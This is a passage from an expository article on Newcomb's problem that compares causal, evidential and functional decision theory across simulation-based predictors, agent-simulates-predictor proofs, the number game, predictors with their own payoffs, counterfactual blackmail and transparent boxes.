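Two-boxing is better in both of the original's states and one-boxing is better in both of the copy's, so neither act is dominant for someone who doesn't know which she is. Under CDT, she has to weigh the possible gain against the possible loss:

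½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

Taking one box has an expected gain of $500,000 and an expected loss of $500, so CDT recommends it. The chooser doesn't need to predict what her counterpart does, because the gain is the same either way.

EDT also recommends one box. Neal finds that if the copy and the original choose alike with probability R, EDT favors one-boxing by $999,000 × R. When R is close to 1, this is about twice CDT's margin, because CDT counts only the effect of the chooser's own current choice, while EDT also counts what that choice indicates about the counterpart's. CDT's margin is $499,500 for each chooser, which adds up to $999,000 for the copy and the original together.

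Some readers of *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post by a mathematics student who arrived at the argument independently, objected that the argument relies on backward causation. It doesn't, because the copy's choice causes the later forecast, and the original's choice affects only which boxes she takes. One reply compares the chooser to someone who knows she descends from a famous person but not whether she is the grandchild or great-grandchild. People often have to act without knowing their exact place in a chain of events, and CDT can handle that kind of ignorance.

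The argument also differs from FDT's. A chooser who may be a simulation can influence either the prediction or the physical choice of boxes, but not both (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*). Under FDT, she decides as if she were setting both at once.

### How the argument developed

Aaronson believed the idea was new when he published *Dude, it's like you read my mind* in November 2005. He defined "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He argued that a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication, so an accurate Predictor must contain another copy of you. That conclusion follows directly from his definition, but the definition doesn't settle whether everything that meets it has a point of view that the chooser might be occupying.

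Neal had thought of the argument much earlier. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006), he mentions that *Mind* rejected his paper on it twenty years before. He says he would find the case for taking both boxes convincing if philosophers had not overlooked how the Predictor manages to be so accurate. Nozick had argued that a friend who can see into the box would always advise taking both. Neal replies that if the chooser is the simulated copy, the friend may not exist, and a simulated friend who understood the situation would advise taking one box.

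Neal's 2026 paper limits the argument to near-perfect prediction because he now thinks a Predictor using ordinary statistics could be accurate enough to make EDT and CDT disagree. Using CDT, he recommends taking both boxes when the Predictor relies on statistics and one box when it simulates the chooser.

### Simulating a chooser and reasoning about one

Neal argues that a Predictor could be right 99.99% of the time only by simulating people's thoughts in detail, along with their surroundings. Someone's choice might depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or on whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. The Predictor can't foresee such things from statistics about other people, because nobody it has observed matches her in that much detail.

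Aaronson makes a similar point with a chooser who remembers a counsellor at summer camp scolding him for hiding candy bars. He counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. A Predictor that can predict this choice must be able to predict almost anything else about him. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", by analogy with problems in computer science that are at least as hard as every other problem in their class.

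A commenter, Wolfgang, objected that the Predictor has to foresee only one choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that a person could base that choice on any memory or feeling she liked. Another commenter doubted this because people's mental powers are limited. Aaronson then clarified that the Predictor must track only what might affect the choice, but he thought this would still require another instance of the chooser at the moment of decision.

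Even if a person could decide by counting letters, most people probably wouldn't. Wolfgang joked that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the Predictor would only have to check whether the chooser knew and accepted it, and the chooser would then do better to take both boxes. The joke raises a serious objection, because many people have settled opinions about Newcomb's problem, and a Predictor could foresee their choices by learning those opinions.

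But settled opinions are unlikely to produce the accuracy Neal has in mind. If one person in 500 is undecided and the Predictor can only guess about her, its accuracy can't exceed 99.9%. A chooser who knows that the Predictor relies on her stated opinion can also work out what is in the box before she acts, like the philosophy student the oracle questioned, so EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes. Neal's claim is therefore plausible for human choosers, though he supports it mainly by the lack of an alternative. In 2006 he wrote that it was up to anyone who took the paradox seriously to suggest another accurate method that didn't involve backward causation.

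If the chooser is a computer program, the Predictor can sometimes prove what it will choose without simulating it. Suppose a program computes a billion digits of π, sorts them, and then outputs "one box" whatever the result. Running it would take a while, but anyone who reads the code can prove what it will output. If the Predictor uses such a proof, no copy has gone through the program's deliberation, so the program has no reason to think it might be a copy. Aaronson compares predicting a person to solving the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No general method can do that, but the Predictor only needs a proof about the program it is dealing with.

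A predictor can simulate the chooser or prove what the chooser will do. FDT recommends one box in both cases, because the proof depends on the chooser's decision function just as a simulation does. CDT, even if it allows for uncertainty about whether one is the real chooser or a simulated one, recommends one box only if the chooser might be inside a simulation. The two theories therefore disagree when the predictor relies on a proof without running a simulation.

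Cooper and colleagues suggest extending the argument beyond literal simulation. If the chooser is sure that something will act exactly as she does, perhaps she should treat it as an exact copy of herself and give some probability to being it. It is hard to see how this would apply to a proof, which contains no one making a choice. Their general method requires only that the chooser estimate a sufficiently smooth relation between her policy and what the Predictor does, so it could even apply to a forecast based on her DNA. CDT would then recommend one-boxing, but only because she had adopted beliefs about who she might be that nothing in the story supports.

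### Whether the copy is conscious

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, so that a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious. Someone who thinks a simulation would have no experiences can conclude from her own experiences that she is the original. Neal accepts that she should then treat the simulation like any statistical method of prediction, and he would advise her to take both boxes.

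She would have to be very confident, though. Let x be her probability of being the copy. CDT recommends one box when xM > (1 − x)T, which is when x exceeds 1/1001 with the usual prizes. Suppose she is 99% sure that simulations are never conscious, and thinks she would be equally likely to be the copy or the original if they were. Then x is 0.005, and CDT still recommends one box, because one-boxing has an expected gain of $5,000 and an expected loss of $995.

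It is also uncertain whether anyone could make such a copy. In classical physics, the Predictor could in principle measure every molecule in the chooser's body to any precision. Quantum physics rules out perfect copying, because nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state without disturbing it. A good simulation may not need that much detail, but Neal suspects that some people's simulations would often choose differently than they would. Programs on ordinary digital computers are easy to copy exactly, but Neal doesn't count a program's choice as the standard problem, which is about how people should decide. He also leaves open whether two identical runs of a conscious program would be two conscious beings or one.

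### Whether the copy cares about the original's money

The simulated copy will probably cease to exist soon after it chooses, and it will never spend any money. If the chooser wouldn't care about the original's money as the copy, she should decide as if she were the original, because only then does her choice matter to her. EDT then recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both, as in the standard problem.

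*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* acknowledges this as a possible weakness. Aaronson stipulates that even a simulated chooser aims to maximise the real one's earnings. Neal argues that indifference to the real chooser's earnings would be bizarre, because the two have almost the same thoughts and neither can rule out being the original. He adds that people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me", and not about people who closely resemble her, would have no reason to care about her future self.

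CDT still recommends one box even if the copy cares only a little about the original's money. With the usual prizes and an even chance of being the copy or the original, the chooser only has to value that money, as the copy, at more than a thousandth of what it would be worth to her as the original.

But Neal's argument may apply too widely. If close resemblance is a reason to care, then each of two exact twins in a prisoner's dilemma should also care about the other's million. CDT would then tell both to decline the $1,000, and they would no longer face a dilemma. To distinguish the two cases, Neal would need a difference other than resemblance, such as the fact that the twins lead separate lives and each has her own use for money.

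### Whether the probability is one half

With one copy and one original, it is natural for the chooser to split their credence evenly between being each, and with the usual prizes the exact split hardly matters. It can matter if the Predictor doesn't always run a simulation. Cooper and colleagues consider a Predictor that tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the chooser and fills the box according to what the copy does, and on heads it fills the box at random, so it is right 75% of the time.

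The chooser's probability of being the copy then depends on how she answers the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug erases her memory of the first waking. "Halfers" think that when she wakes, the probability of heads is still 1/2, because she always knew she would wake. "Thirders" say it is 1/3, because on average only a third of the wakings follow heads. Similarly, a halfer facing this Predictor thinks she has a 1/4 chance of being the copy, while a thirder thinks she has a 1/3 chance.

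If T is $1,000, CDT recommends that both the halfer and the thirder take one box. If T is $400,000, the halfer calculates that one-boxing has an expected gain of $250,000 and an expected loss of $300,000, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. For the thirder, the expected gain is about $333,000 and the expected loss about $267,000, so CDT recommends taking one. The thirder's choice is also the better policy to adopt in advance, since one-boxers average $750,000 and two-boxers $650,000.

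There is a reason for this. If the Predictor runs a simulation with probability e and otherwise tosses a coin to fill the box, there are on average e copies per original, so a thirder assigns probability e/(1 + e) to being the copy. CDT then recommends taking one box when eM > T, that is, when e > r. EDT recommends one box under the same condition when the Predictor reads the chooser with probability e and otherwise guesses.

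Armstrong (2011) uses "anthropic decision theory" to avoid the dispute. This theory looks for the right decision in such problems without first working out the probability of being one person or another. He says it resembles EDT more than CDT, so it is not much help to someone who wants a causal reason to take one box.

### Several unreliable simulations

If the chooser randomises, a Predictor that runs one simulation of her fills the box with exactly the probability that she takes one box, which makes it Aaronson's Predictor that matches the odds. Under CDT, she should take both boxes with certainty if such a Predictor uses some other method, but one box with certainty if it uses a simulation, because each instance of her then gains on average by one-boxing.

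The best policy is different if the Predictor runs more than one simulation. A Predictor that can't measure a brain precisely might add random variation to represent what it doesn't know, run the simulation several times and go by the majority. Neal analyses a case with three copies in which the choices vary only because the chooser deliberately randomises. Let s be the probability with which the original and each copy take one box. The probability that at least two copies do so is 3s²(1 − s) + s³, and the original's expected payoff is

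M[3s²(1 − s) + s³] + T(1 − s).

With the usual prizes, this is highest when s is about 0.99983. The original then expects $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than she would get by always taking one box. A single copy that takes both boxes doesn't change the majority, so a tiny chance of two-boxing barely affects the prediction and sometimes earns the original an extra $1,000. Neal thinks this refutes the idea that the original and her copies are one person who must always make the same choice.

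A chooser who doesn't know which of the four she is reaches the same figure from the inside. She has a 1/4 chance of being the original, who loses $1,000 by one-boxing, and a 3/4 chance of being a copy. A copy's choice matters only if the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2s(1 − s). The causal gain from one-boxing is therefore

¾ × 2s(1 − s) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000.

This is zero at Neal's value of s. Two-boxing becomes better if she expects everyone to one-box slightly more often than that, and one-boxing becomes better if she expects them to do so slightly less often, so her plan is stable.

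Always taking both boxes is stable too. If she is sure that all the others will do so, no single copy can change the majority, and one-boxing would only lose her an expected $250. One-boxing is worthwhile only if she thinks each of the others has at least about a 1 in 6,000 chance of doing it. CDT can therefore endorse both a plan that earns $1,000 and one that earns slightly over a million. EDT would choose the higher-earning plan if she took her own probability as evidence of everyone else's.

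Cooper and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if a chooser who expects to follow it has no causal reason to depart from it. Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997 that, for a thirder, the best policy to adopt in advance is always ratifiable when the only dependence is through exact copies of the chooser, though other policies may be ratifiable too. Cooper and colleagues extend this result by redescribing other problems as if they involved copies. For example, suppose a twin cooperates with probability 1/6 + 2s² − (4/3)s³ when the chooser cooperates with probability s. This is equivalent to a twin that runs three copies of the chooser and does what the majority does five times out of six. With enough copies, this method can approximate any relation that has no sudden jumps. It does not fit a Predictor that detects s directly and fills the box whenever s is above one half, because a tiny change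 in s can take the box from certainly empty to certainly full.

### Whether this is still Newcomb's problem

The chooser in the standard problem knows that the Predictor has already filled the boxes, but she doesn't know this if she might be the copy. Neal concedes that one could reject the simulation case for that reason, since his own conditions require the chooser to know the set-up. Lewis's statement of the problem also seems to exclude the simulation case, because he says that nothing the chooser does now affects whether she gets the million. Bermúdez's definition excludes it whenever EDT and CDT agree.

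The two problems are not equivalent for CDT, however closely their stories match, because the act has no effect on the contents of the box in the original but may determine them when the Predictor runs a simulation. If the copy always makes the same choice as the chooser, EDT values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000, as with any infallible Predictor. FDT also treats the problem like the original, since it was designed for Predictors that model the chooser's reasoning. A description of an almost infallible Predictor is therefore enough to apply EDT, but applying CDT also requires knowing how the Predictor works.

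Neal thinks one-boxers lose some of their best support whichever way this is settled. Many people find one-boxing most attractive when the Predictor is almost never wrong. If only a simulation can be that accurate, then either the case is not a genuine Newcomb problem or CDT also recommends one-boxing, and either way their intuition gives no reason to prefer EDT. A committed evidential decision theorist can reply that she never relied on near-perfect accuracy, because EDT recommends one-boxing even when the Predictor is right only 51% of the time.

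## Reversing the roles of chooser and Predictor

A Predictor that simulates the chooser needs more computing power than she has. In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a case in which the chooser has more computing power than the Predictor and can work out its forecast before she chooses. Vladimir Slepnev published it in May 2011 under the name "agent simulates predictor". Drescher credited Wei Dai and others, who had already discussed versions of the prisoner's dilemma with a similar difficulty.

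### How more computing power can cost a million dollars

The chooser is a computer program. The Predictor can't run her from start to finish, so it relies on a general understanding of her decision theory and of how much she is able to compute. She can simulate the Predictor in full. Drescher's reasoning then goes as follows:

1. The chooser simulates the Predictor and learns its forecast, which tells her what is in the opaque box.
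2. She now regards the contents as settled. The probability that the box is full is either 1 or 0, and it is the same whichever act she supposes she will perform, so p equals q.
3. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, and she takes both boxes.
4. The Predictor can follow steps 1 to 3 without simulating her, because they lead to the same act whatever she finds. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.
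5. Her simulation shows an empty box, and she leaves with $1,000.

The story is consistent because the Predictor's prediction and the chooser's simulation of the Predictor are both correct. But a program too weak to simulate the Predictor might have taken only one box, and the Predictor could have foreseen this and filled that box.

CDT recommends taking both boxes with or without the simulation. EDT changes its recommendation when p and q become equal, as it does for someone who has seen the result of Pollock's genetic test. Drescher's target was Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), which combines updateless choice with the idea, shared with FDT, that a decision is the output of an algorithm (Soares and Fallenstein, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, 2015).

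An updateless chooser can also fall into this trap. She sets aside what she observes, but she derives the forecast from facts about the Predictor that she had from the start, so being updateless doesn't require her to ignore it.

### Two cases with proofs

Drescher's argument is informal, and it may not hold up when made precise. In the formal versions, the chooser and the Predictor both reason by searching for mathematical proofs, using different axioms.

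Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. ZFC is the usual set of axioms for set theory, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. ZFC is stronger and can prove things that PA cannot, including that PA is sound, meaning that every statement with a proof in PA is true.

The strength of a party's axioms is separate from its computing power. Someone with ZFC may have time only for short proofs, while someone with the weaker PA may have time to write out another program's entire calculation. In both cases below, one party has the stronger axioms and the other runs the longer search.

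The chooser looks for a proof that one of her acts would bring a given payoff, trying $1,001,000 first, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing. She performs the act named in the first proof she finds, and takes both boxes if she finds none. The Predictor looks for a proof of what she will do. It fills the opaque box if it proves that she will one-box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

Both results depend on a lemma about any calculation that is sure to finish within a known time and return either "one" or "two". ZFC has a short proof that the statement "the answer is one" is equivalent to the statement "PA can prove that the answer is one". If PA can prove that the answer is "one", then it is, because PA is sound. Conversely, if the answer is "one", PA can prove this by setting out the calculation line by line. The ZFC proof is short because it only shows that PA could go through the calculation,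 without doing so itself.

The chooser reasons in ZFC, and the Predictor searches at length for proofs in PA. By the lemma, the chooser can prove that the Predictor will fill the box if and only if she one-boxes.

- She finds no proof that two-boxing would bring $1,001,000. If she did find one, she would take both boxes, the Predictor would prove that she does, and the box would be empty. ZFC would then prove two different payoffs for the same act, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent.
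- For the same reason, she finds no proof that one-boxing would bring $1,001,000, or that two-boxing would bring $1,000,000.
- She does find a proof that one-boxing would bring $1,000,000, so she takes one box.
- Her search is finite, so the Predictor can trace it in PA. It proves that she one-boxes and fills the box.

The chooser runs a long proof search in PA, and the Predictor reasons in ZFC. The Predictor now applies the lemma to its own forecast and proves that it will fill the box if and only if the chooser can prove in PA that the Predictor will fill it.

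- Suppose it fills the box. The chooser can then prove that the box is full, and so that two-boxing would bring $1,001,000. That is the first thing she looks for, so she takes both boxes.
- Suppose it leaves the box empty. She can prove that too. Her searches for the two larger sums fail, she proves that two-boxing would bring $1,000, and she takes both boxes.
- She two-boxes on either supposition. The Predictor can prove all this in a few steps of ZFC, so it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.

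She gets $1,000, although she follows the same search procedure that earned $1,000,000 in the other case.

A forum post, *agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, proves both results in an idealised setting where proofs can be any length, and credits the idea to Jessica Taylor. The chooser and the Predictor consult "oracles", imaginary devices that can tell at once whether a statement has a proof. The party with the weaker axioms gets the more powerful oracle. Because both results still hold in this setting, they don't depend on particular limits on how long either party may search for a proof.

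The post calls the first case "agent trusts predictor", and that trust is the important difference between the cases. With ZFC, the chooser can prove that the forecast will match her act without knowing what the forecast is. With PA and a long search, she can work out the forecast but can't prove that the Predictor's axioms are reliable. This offers a possible defence of her two-boxing, though not a very satisfying one. A Predictor with inconsistent axioms could prove anything, so its forecast would be no evidence about her act. But she concludes that one-boxing would bring nothing because the box is empty, and it is empty only because the Predictor could prove that she would not one-box.

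### When the chooser really decides

People who discussed Drescher's case disagreed about whether it was new. One view is that it reduces to the standard problem. If the Predictor can foresee the result of the chooser's simulation, then her procedure has already settled what she will do, and her real decision came earlier. Asking what she should have decided then is the standard problem.

There is a good argument for this when she can choose whether to run the simulation. Suppose she can plan either to leave the simulation alone and take one box, or to run it and then take both. The Predictor has already foreseen which plan she will follow. Under EDT, the first plan is worth $1,000,000 and the second $1,000. Under CDT, the second is worth $1,000 more than the first, whatever the box holds. For both theories, this choice is equivalent to Newcomb's problem with an infallible Predictor. EDT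 therefore recommends not running the simulation even though it is free, just as it can recommend refusing a free genetic test.

But once a chooser knows the forecast, her choice is a different problem for EDT, because p − q has fallen to zero. The chooser in the formal cases also never gets the earlier choice, because her procedure runs through its list of proofs with no step at which she could decide to stop calculating or to ignore the results.

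The opposing view is that Drescher's case belongs to a different class of problem, because the outcome depends on how the chooser decides as well as on what she chooses. In the usual problem with an infallible Predictor, any two programs that take one box earn the same amount. In Drescher's case they may earn different amounts, because the Predictor can follow some kinds of reasoning but not others.

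For example, suppose a Predictor with limited time runs the chooser's program for N steps and assumes that she will two-box if she hasn't finished by then.

| The program | Forecast | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box within N steps | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| Calculates for more than N steps, then takes one box | Two-boxing | $0 |
| Takes both boxes within N steps | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
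| Calculates for more than N steps, then takes both boxes | Two-boxing | $1,000 |

The first two programs perform the same act, but one earns a million dollars and the other earns nothing. A complete description of this problem therefore has to include the running time.

Even a chooser who knows about the limit may be unable to meet it if she insists on proving what to do. Suppose N is an enormous random number. Writing N down takes about log₂N binary digits, and any proof about what this Predictor will do has to include them. There are roughly N strings of that length, so a program that searches for a proof by trying every string will run out of time before it finds one. A program that takes one box without looking for a proof can finish in time.

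The second view is right about such cases, but it can make them sound more arbitrary than they are. The Predictor tries to forecast the act, and the method matters only because some methods make the act harder to forecast. If the Predictor instead paid programs for picking the first option in alphabetical order, it would be rewarding a style of thinking for its own sake. The method would matter less if the Predictor could learn from a long run of earlier choices, because it could then recognise a consistent one-boxer without understanding how she reasons. One of the posts collected on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* raises the question in its title of whether the problem is "fair", which depends on what a decision theory should be judged on.

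So each side is right about a different stage. Before she simulates the Predictor, the chooser faces Newcomb's problem if her plan is still open and the Predictor can foresee it. Afterwards, EDT and CDT agree on what she should choose. To win the million, she has to settle on one box before the simulation and keep to that plan after seeing the forecast. She would then be giving up $1,000 she knows she could take, as she would if the boxes were transparent.

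FDT was supposed to recommend one-boxing because the Predictor would have forecast it if the chooser's procedure had returned "one box". In the formal cases, the chooser has to rely instead on conditionals she can prove, of the form "if I take one box, I get such-and-such". When she has PA, she can prove that if she takes one box, she gets nothing. Her failure counts against this way of making FDT precise.

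*Embedded Agency* (2019), which covers the problems facing choosers who are part of the world they reason about, describes one possible replacement. A chooser could treat exact copies of herself as wholly under her "logical control", and treat her control as much weaker over approximate models of her and over others who merely resemble her. How to measure this control is still an open question. Drescher's Predictor is a hard case for any such measure because it predicts her act correctly every time without being anything like a copy of her.

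### The number game

In a game that Slepnev also described in 2011, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player earns the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither earns anything. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a human playing against a program that follows UDT and can simulate her completely. The human doesn't know exactly how UDT works but has heard that it is very good at prediction. She reasons that if she writes 9, the program will predict this and write 1, so she writes 9. The program does predict it, and writes 1 because any higher number would earn it nothing.

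The human earns $9 and the program $1, although the program is by far the better predictor. Soares and Fallenstein compare her position to a "first mover advantage". She demands 9 rather than 10 because if she demanded 10, the program would get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to keep the total down.

The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces the game to numbers from 0 to 3. If we leave out 0 and 3, the dollar payoffs are as follows, with the human's first.

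| | Program writes 1 | Program writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human writes 1 | 1; 1 | 1; 2 |
| Human writes 2 | 2; 1 | 0; 0 |

Despite the post's title, several readers thought this game was closer to Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Defecting is dominant in a prisoner's dilemma, but here the best reply to a 2 is a 1. The game doesn't match Chicken exactly either, because a player who writes 1 earns $1 whatever the other player writes, whereas a driver who swerves would rather the other driver swerved too.

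The human can have an advantage even if the simulation is imperfect. Suppose that when she writes 2, the program recognises this with probability *a* and writes 1, and otherwise writes 2. Writing 2 then earns her 2*a* dollars on average, and writing 1 earns her $1 for certain, so she should write 2 if *a* is more than one half.

One reader observed that a player who wrote down a number in plain view and then left the room would do just as well. Another pointed out that a rock resting on the accelerator would win at Chicken against any intelligent driver. The human in the number game makes no binding commitment, but the program can predict her move and so has to treat it as already made. Simulating the other player amounts to moving second, because the simulator knows the other player's move and can pick the best reply, which is 1 if the other player has written 9. A chooser who has simulated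 her Predictor does best by taking both boxes, whichever forecast it made.

It isn't obvious that the program should give in. Suppose its policy is to write 5 whatever the human writes. If she foresees this, she will write 5 too and the program will earn $5, but otherwise she will write 9 and it will earn nothing. If she foresees it with probability x, the policy earns $5x on average, compared with $1 for giving in, so it is better whenever x is above 0.2. The human in the story bases her choice on her beliefs about UDT, so her number may well depend on the program's policy, and a theory that selects policies should take that into account. The program's poor result follows only if she would write 9 whatever its policy was.

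### The Predictor's own decision

Most discussions of Newcomb's problem give the Predictor a track record but no aims. The game-theoretic cases raise the question of what it has to gain. The simplest assumption is that it cares only about being right, so it gets 1 point for a correct prediction and 0 for a mistake.

| | She takes one box | She takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor forecasts one-boxing | 1 | 0 |
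| Predictor forecasts two-boxing | 0 | 1 |

The Predictor should forecast one-boxing if it thinks the chooser is more than 50% likely to one-box, and two-boxing if it thinks the probability is below 50%. In the standard problem, its forecast doesn't influence her choice, and gives it no further evidence about her once it has taken account of everything it knows. EDT and CDT therefore give the Predictor the same advice, although they disagree about what the chooser should do.

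If the chooser and the Predictor are both players in a single game, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pair of acts such that neither player could gain by changing only their own act. Two-boxing is dominant for the chooser, and the Predictor's best reply is to forecast it, so the only equilibrium is two-boxing and a forecast of two-boxing. The chooser earns $1,000 in this equilibrium and would much prefer the outcome in which she one-boxes and the Predictor foresees it. The Predictor is indifferent between these outcomes because it earns its point in both.

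The forecasting task changes if the chooser can find out the forecast. She then has four possible policies.

| If the forecast is one-boxing | If the forecast is two-boxing | Forecasts that would come true | Her earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | One-boxing only | $1,000,000 after a correct forecast |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | Two-boxing only | $1,000 after a correct forecast |
| One box | Both boxes | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
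| Both boxes | One box | Neither | $1,001,000 or $0 |

No Predictor can be accurate if the chooser follows the last policy and knows the forecast. *Embedded Agency* concludes that a Predictor facing such a chooser either isn't accurate or must keep its forecast to itself. If she follows the third policy, she makes any forecast come true, so the Predictor can control what she does by deciding what to tell her. A Predictor that cares only about accuracy has no reason to steer her toward either outcome, but one that prefers one of the outcomes would also be choosing for her.

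### Predictors with preferences

Sobel's prisoner's dilemmas between chooser and Predictor require a Predictor that has such a preference. Two-boxing and a forecast of two-boxing still form an equilibrium, but both players would prefer that the chooser take one box and the Predictor foresee it. We can construct such a case by giving the Predictor 2 points for correctly forecasting one-boxing, 1 for correctly forecasting two-boxing and 0 for a mistake. Each cell lists the chooser's payoff and then the Predictor's.

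| | Predictor forecasts one-boxing | Predictor forecasts two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000; 2 points | $0; 0 points |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000; 0 points | $1,000; 1 point |

The extra point gives the two players a common interest that they lacked when the Predictor cared only about accuracy. Sobel thought this might allow "cooperative reasoning", in which players ask which outcome it would be best to bring about together. The chooser still has a reason to break any such understanding, because two-boxing adds $1,000 once the Predictor has kept its side.

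A prisoner's dilemma in the stricter sense requires each player to have a dominant act, and with these payoffs the Predictor has none, because its best forecast depends on what it expects her to do. For "two-boxing" to be its dominant forecast, it would have to prefer making that forecast even when it was wrong. A Predictor that paid the prizes with its own money might have such preferences. Suppose it also gains $1,500,000 whenever she leaves the thousand behind, and places no value on accuracy.

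| | Predictor forecasts one-boxing | Predictor forecasts two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000; $500,000 | $0; $1,500,000 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000; −$1,001,000 | $1,000; −$1,000 |

Forecasting two-boxing now saves the Predictor a million dollars whatever the chooser does, and two-boxing still earns her an extra thousand. Both would prefer the upper left cell to the lower right one, so this is a full prisoner's dilemma. But the second player is hardly a predictor any more, because it has a reason to forecast two-boxing for everyone. A chooser who knows this should set both p and q close to zero, and EDT then agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes. For the two theories to conflict again, she would need some other reason to think that its choice matches hers, such as the similarity between Lewis's two prisoners.

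A Predictor doesn't need a stake in the prizes to sustain the repeated cooperation that *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* recommends. If a Predictor wants only to be right, and expects a chooser who has taken both boxes once to keep doing so, it will leave every later box empty because that is its best forecast.

### A Predictor that makes threats

In Soares and Fallenstein's "counterfactual blackmail", the Predictor's preferences explain why it makes a prediction at all. A rich program trades on the stock market, and a researcher who has its source code can predict it perfectly. The researcher has a computer virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million within a day. Being very averse to risk, the researcher will release the virus only if quite sure that the program will pay. In millions of dollars, with the program's payoff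 first and its loss from the virus taken as exactly 150, the outcomes are:

| | Researcher releases the virus | Researcher does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Program's policy is to pay | −100; 100 | 0; 0 |
| Program's policy is to refuse | −150; −150 | 0; 0 |

Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this and so releases the virus. A program that would refuse never receives the threat. Soares and Fallenstein use the case to argue for selecting policies. They point out that CDT itself would recommend building a program that refuses, if the builder acts before the researcher makes a prediction.

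The researcher doesn't have to be a perfect predictor for the threat to be worthwhile. If the program will pay with probability x, the researcher gains 100x − 150(1 − x) on average by releasing the virus, which is positive when x is above 0.6. A risk-averse researcher would want a higher probability.

The conflict resembles the one in Newcomb's problem if the program chooses its policy after the researcher has made the prediction but before learning whether the virus is out. Paying is then $50 million better if the researcher has released the virus and no worse if not, so CDT favours a policy of paying. Let p be the probability that there is no virus given a policy of refusing, and q the same probability given a policy of paying. By the general inequality for dominant acts, EDT favours refusing when

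150(p − q) > 50(1 − q).

With a perfect predictor, p is 1 and q is 0, so EDT recommends refusing by a margin of $100 million. The bonus for the dominant policy is $50 million in one state and nothing in the other, so no rescaling can make this exactly the two-box problem. After the program has seen the virus, EDT recommends paying, as CDT does, because the act is no longer evidence about whether the researcher released the virus.

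## Boxes the chooser can see into, and predictions made at other times

Once the program in counterfactual blackmail has seen the virus, it knows what the researcher predicted, and EDT agrees with CDT. The two theories also agree in Newcomb's problem if both boxes are transparent, because the chooser can see what was predicted. She sees $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in the other, and can take the second box alone or both. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares take from a 2006 book by Drescher, the Predictor put the $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it expected her to take only that box when she saw that both were full.

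Because she can see the million, p − q is zero, and EDT recommends taking both boxes, which gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. CDT also recommends taking both, as it did when the box was opaque.

FDT recommends taking one box even though the chooser can see the million. It distinguishes what her decision procedure returns on seeing a full box from what it returns on seeing an empty one, and she is now setting the first of these outputs. If she supposes that it is "two boxes", she must also suppose that the Predictor very probably foresaw this and left the box empty. With a Predictor that is right 99% of the time, returning "one box" is worth at least $990,000 and returning "two boxes" at most $11,000. The exact figures depend on what she would do if the box were empty.

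The words "on seeing both boxes full" are essential to the problem. If the Predictor forecast only whether the chooser would take one box, a chooser who takes one box exactly when the million is missing would make every forecast wrong. MacDermott and colleagues point out that such a chooser also falsifies the purely statistical claim that 99% of one-boxers find a full box and 99% of two-boxers an empty one, so the difficulty isn't about causation. One earlier writer banned such policies. MacDermott and colleagues instead let the forecast depend on the chooser's decision rule. What she would do on seeing a full box is a fact about her rule, so the Predictor can be right about it even if it then shows her an empty box.

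### Policies as acts

The chooser has four policies, because she can respond in two ways to a full box and in two ways to an empty one. The Predictor forecasts only her response to a full box. The last column gives the average payoff when that forecast is right 99% of the time.

| Policy | Box is full | Box is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
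| Always take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| One box if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Both boxes if full, one if empty | $1,001,000 | $0 | $10,010 |

The first two rows are Newcomb's table. If we treat policies as acts and let p and q be the probabilities of a full box given each policy, we get the original problem.

The third policy is slightly better than always taking one box, because it collects the $1,000 when there is nothing else to collect. An evidential decision theorist who chooses a policy before looking prefers it to always taking both boxes when

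(p − q)M > pT.

If the Predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of chooser, this requires an accuracy above about 0.50025, compared with 0.5005 in the original problem.

Which policy CDT recommends depends on when the chooser adopts it. If the Predictor has already made its forecast, CDT recommends always taking both boxes, because that policy is at least as good as any other in both columns. If the Predictor has not yet made its forecast, her policy can influence it, and CDT recommends the third policy, just as it recommends committing in advance to taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

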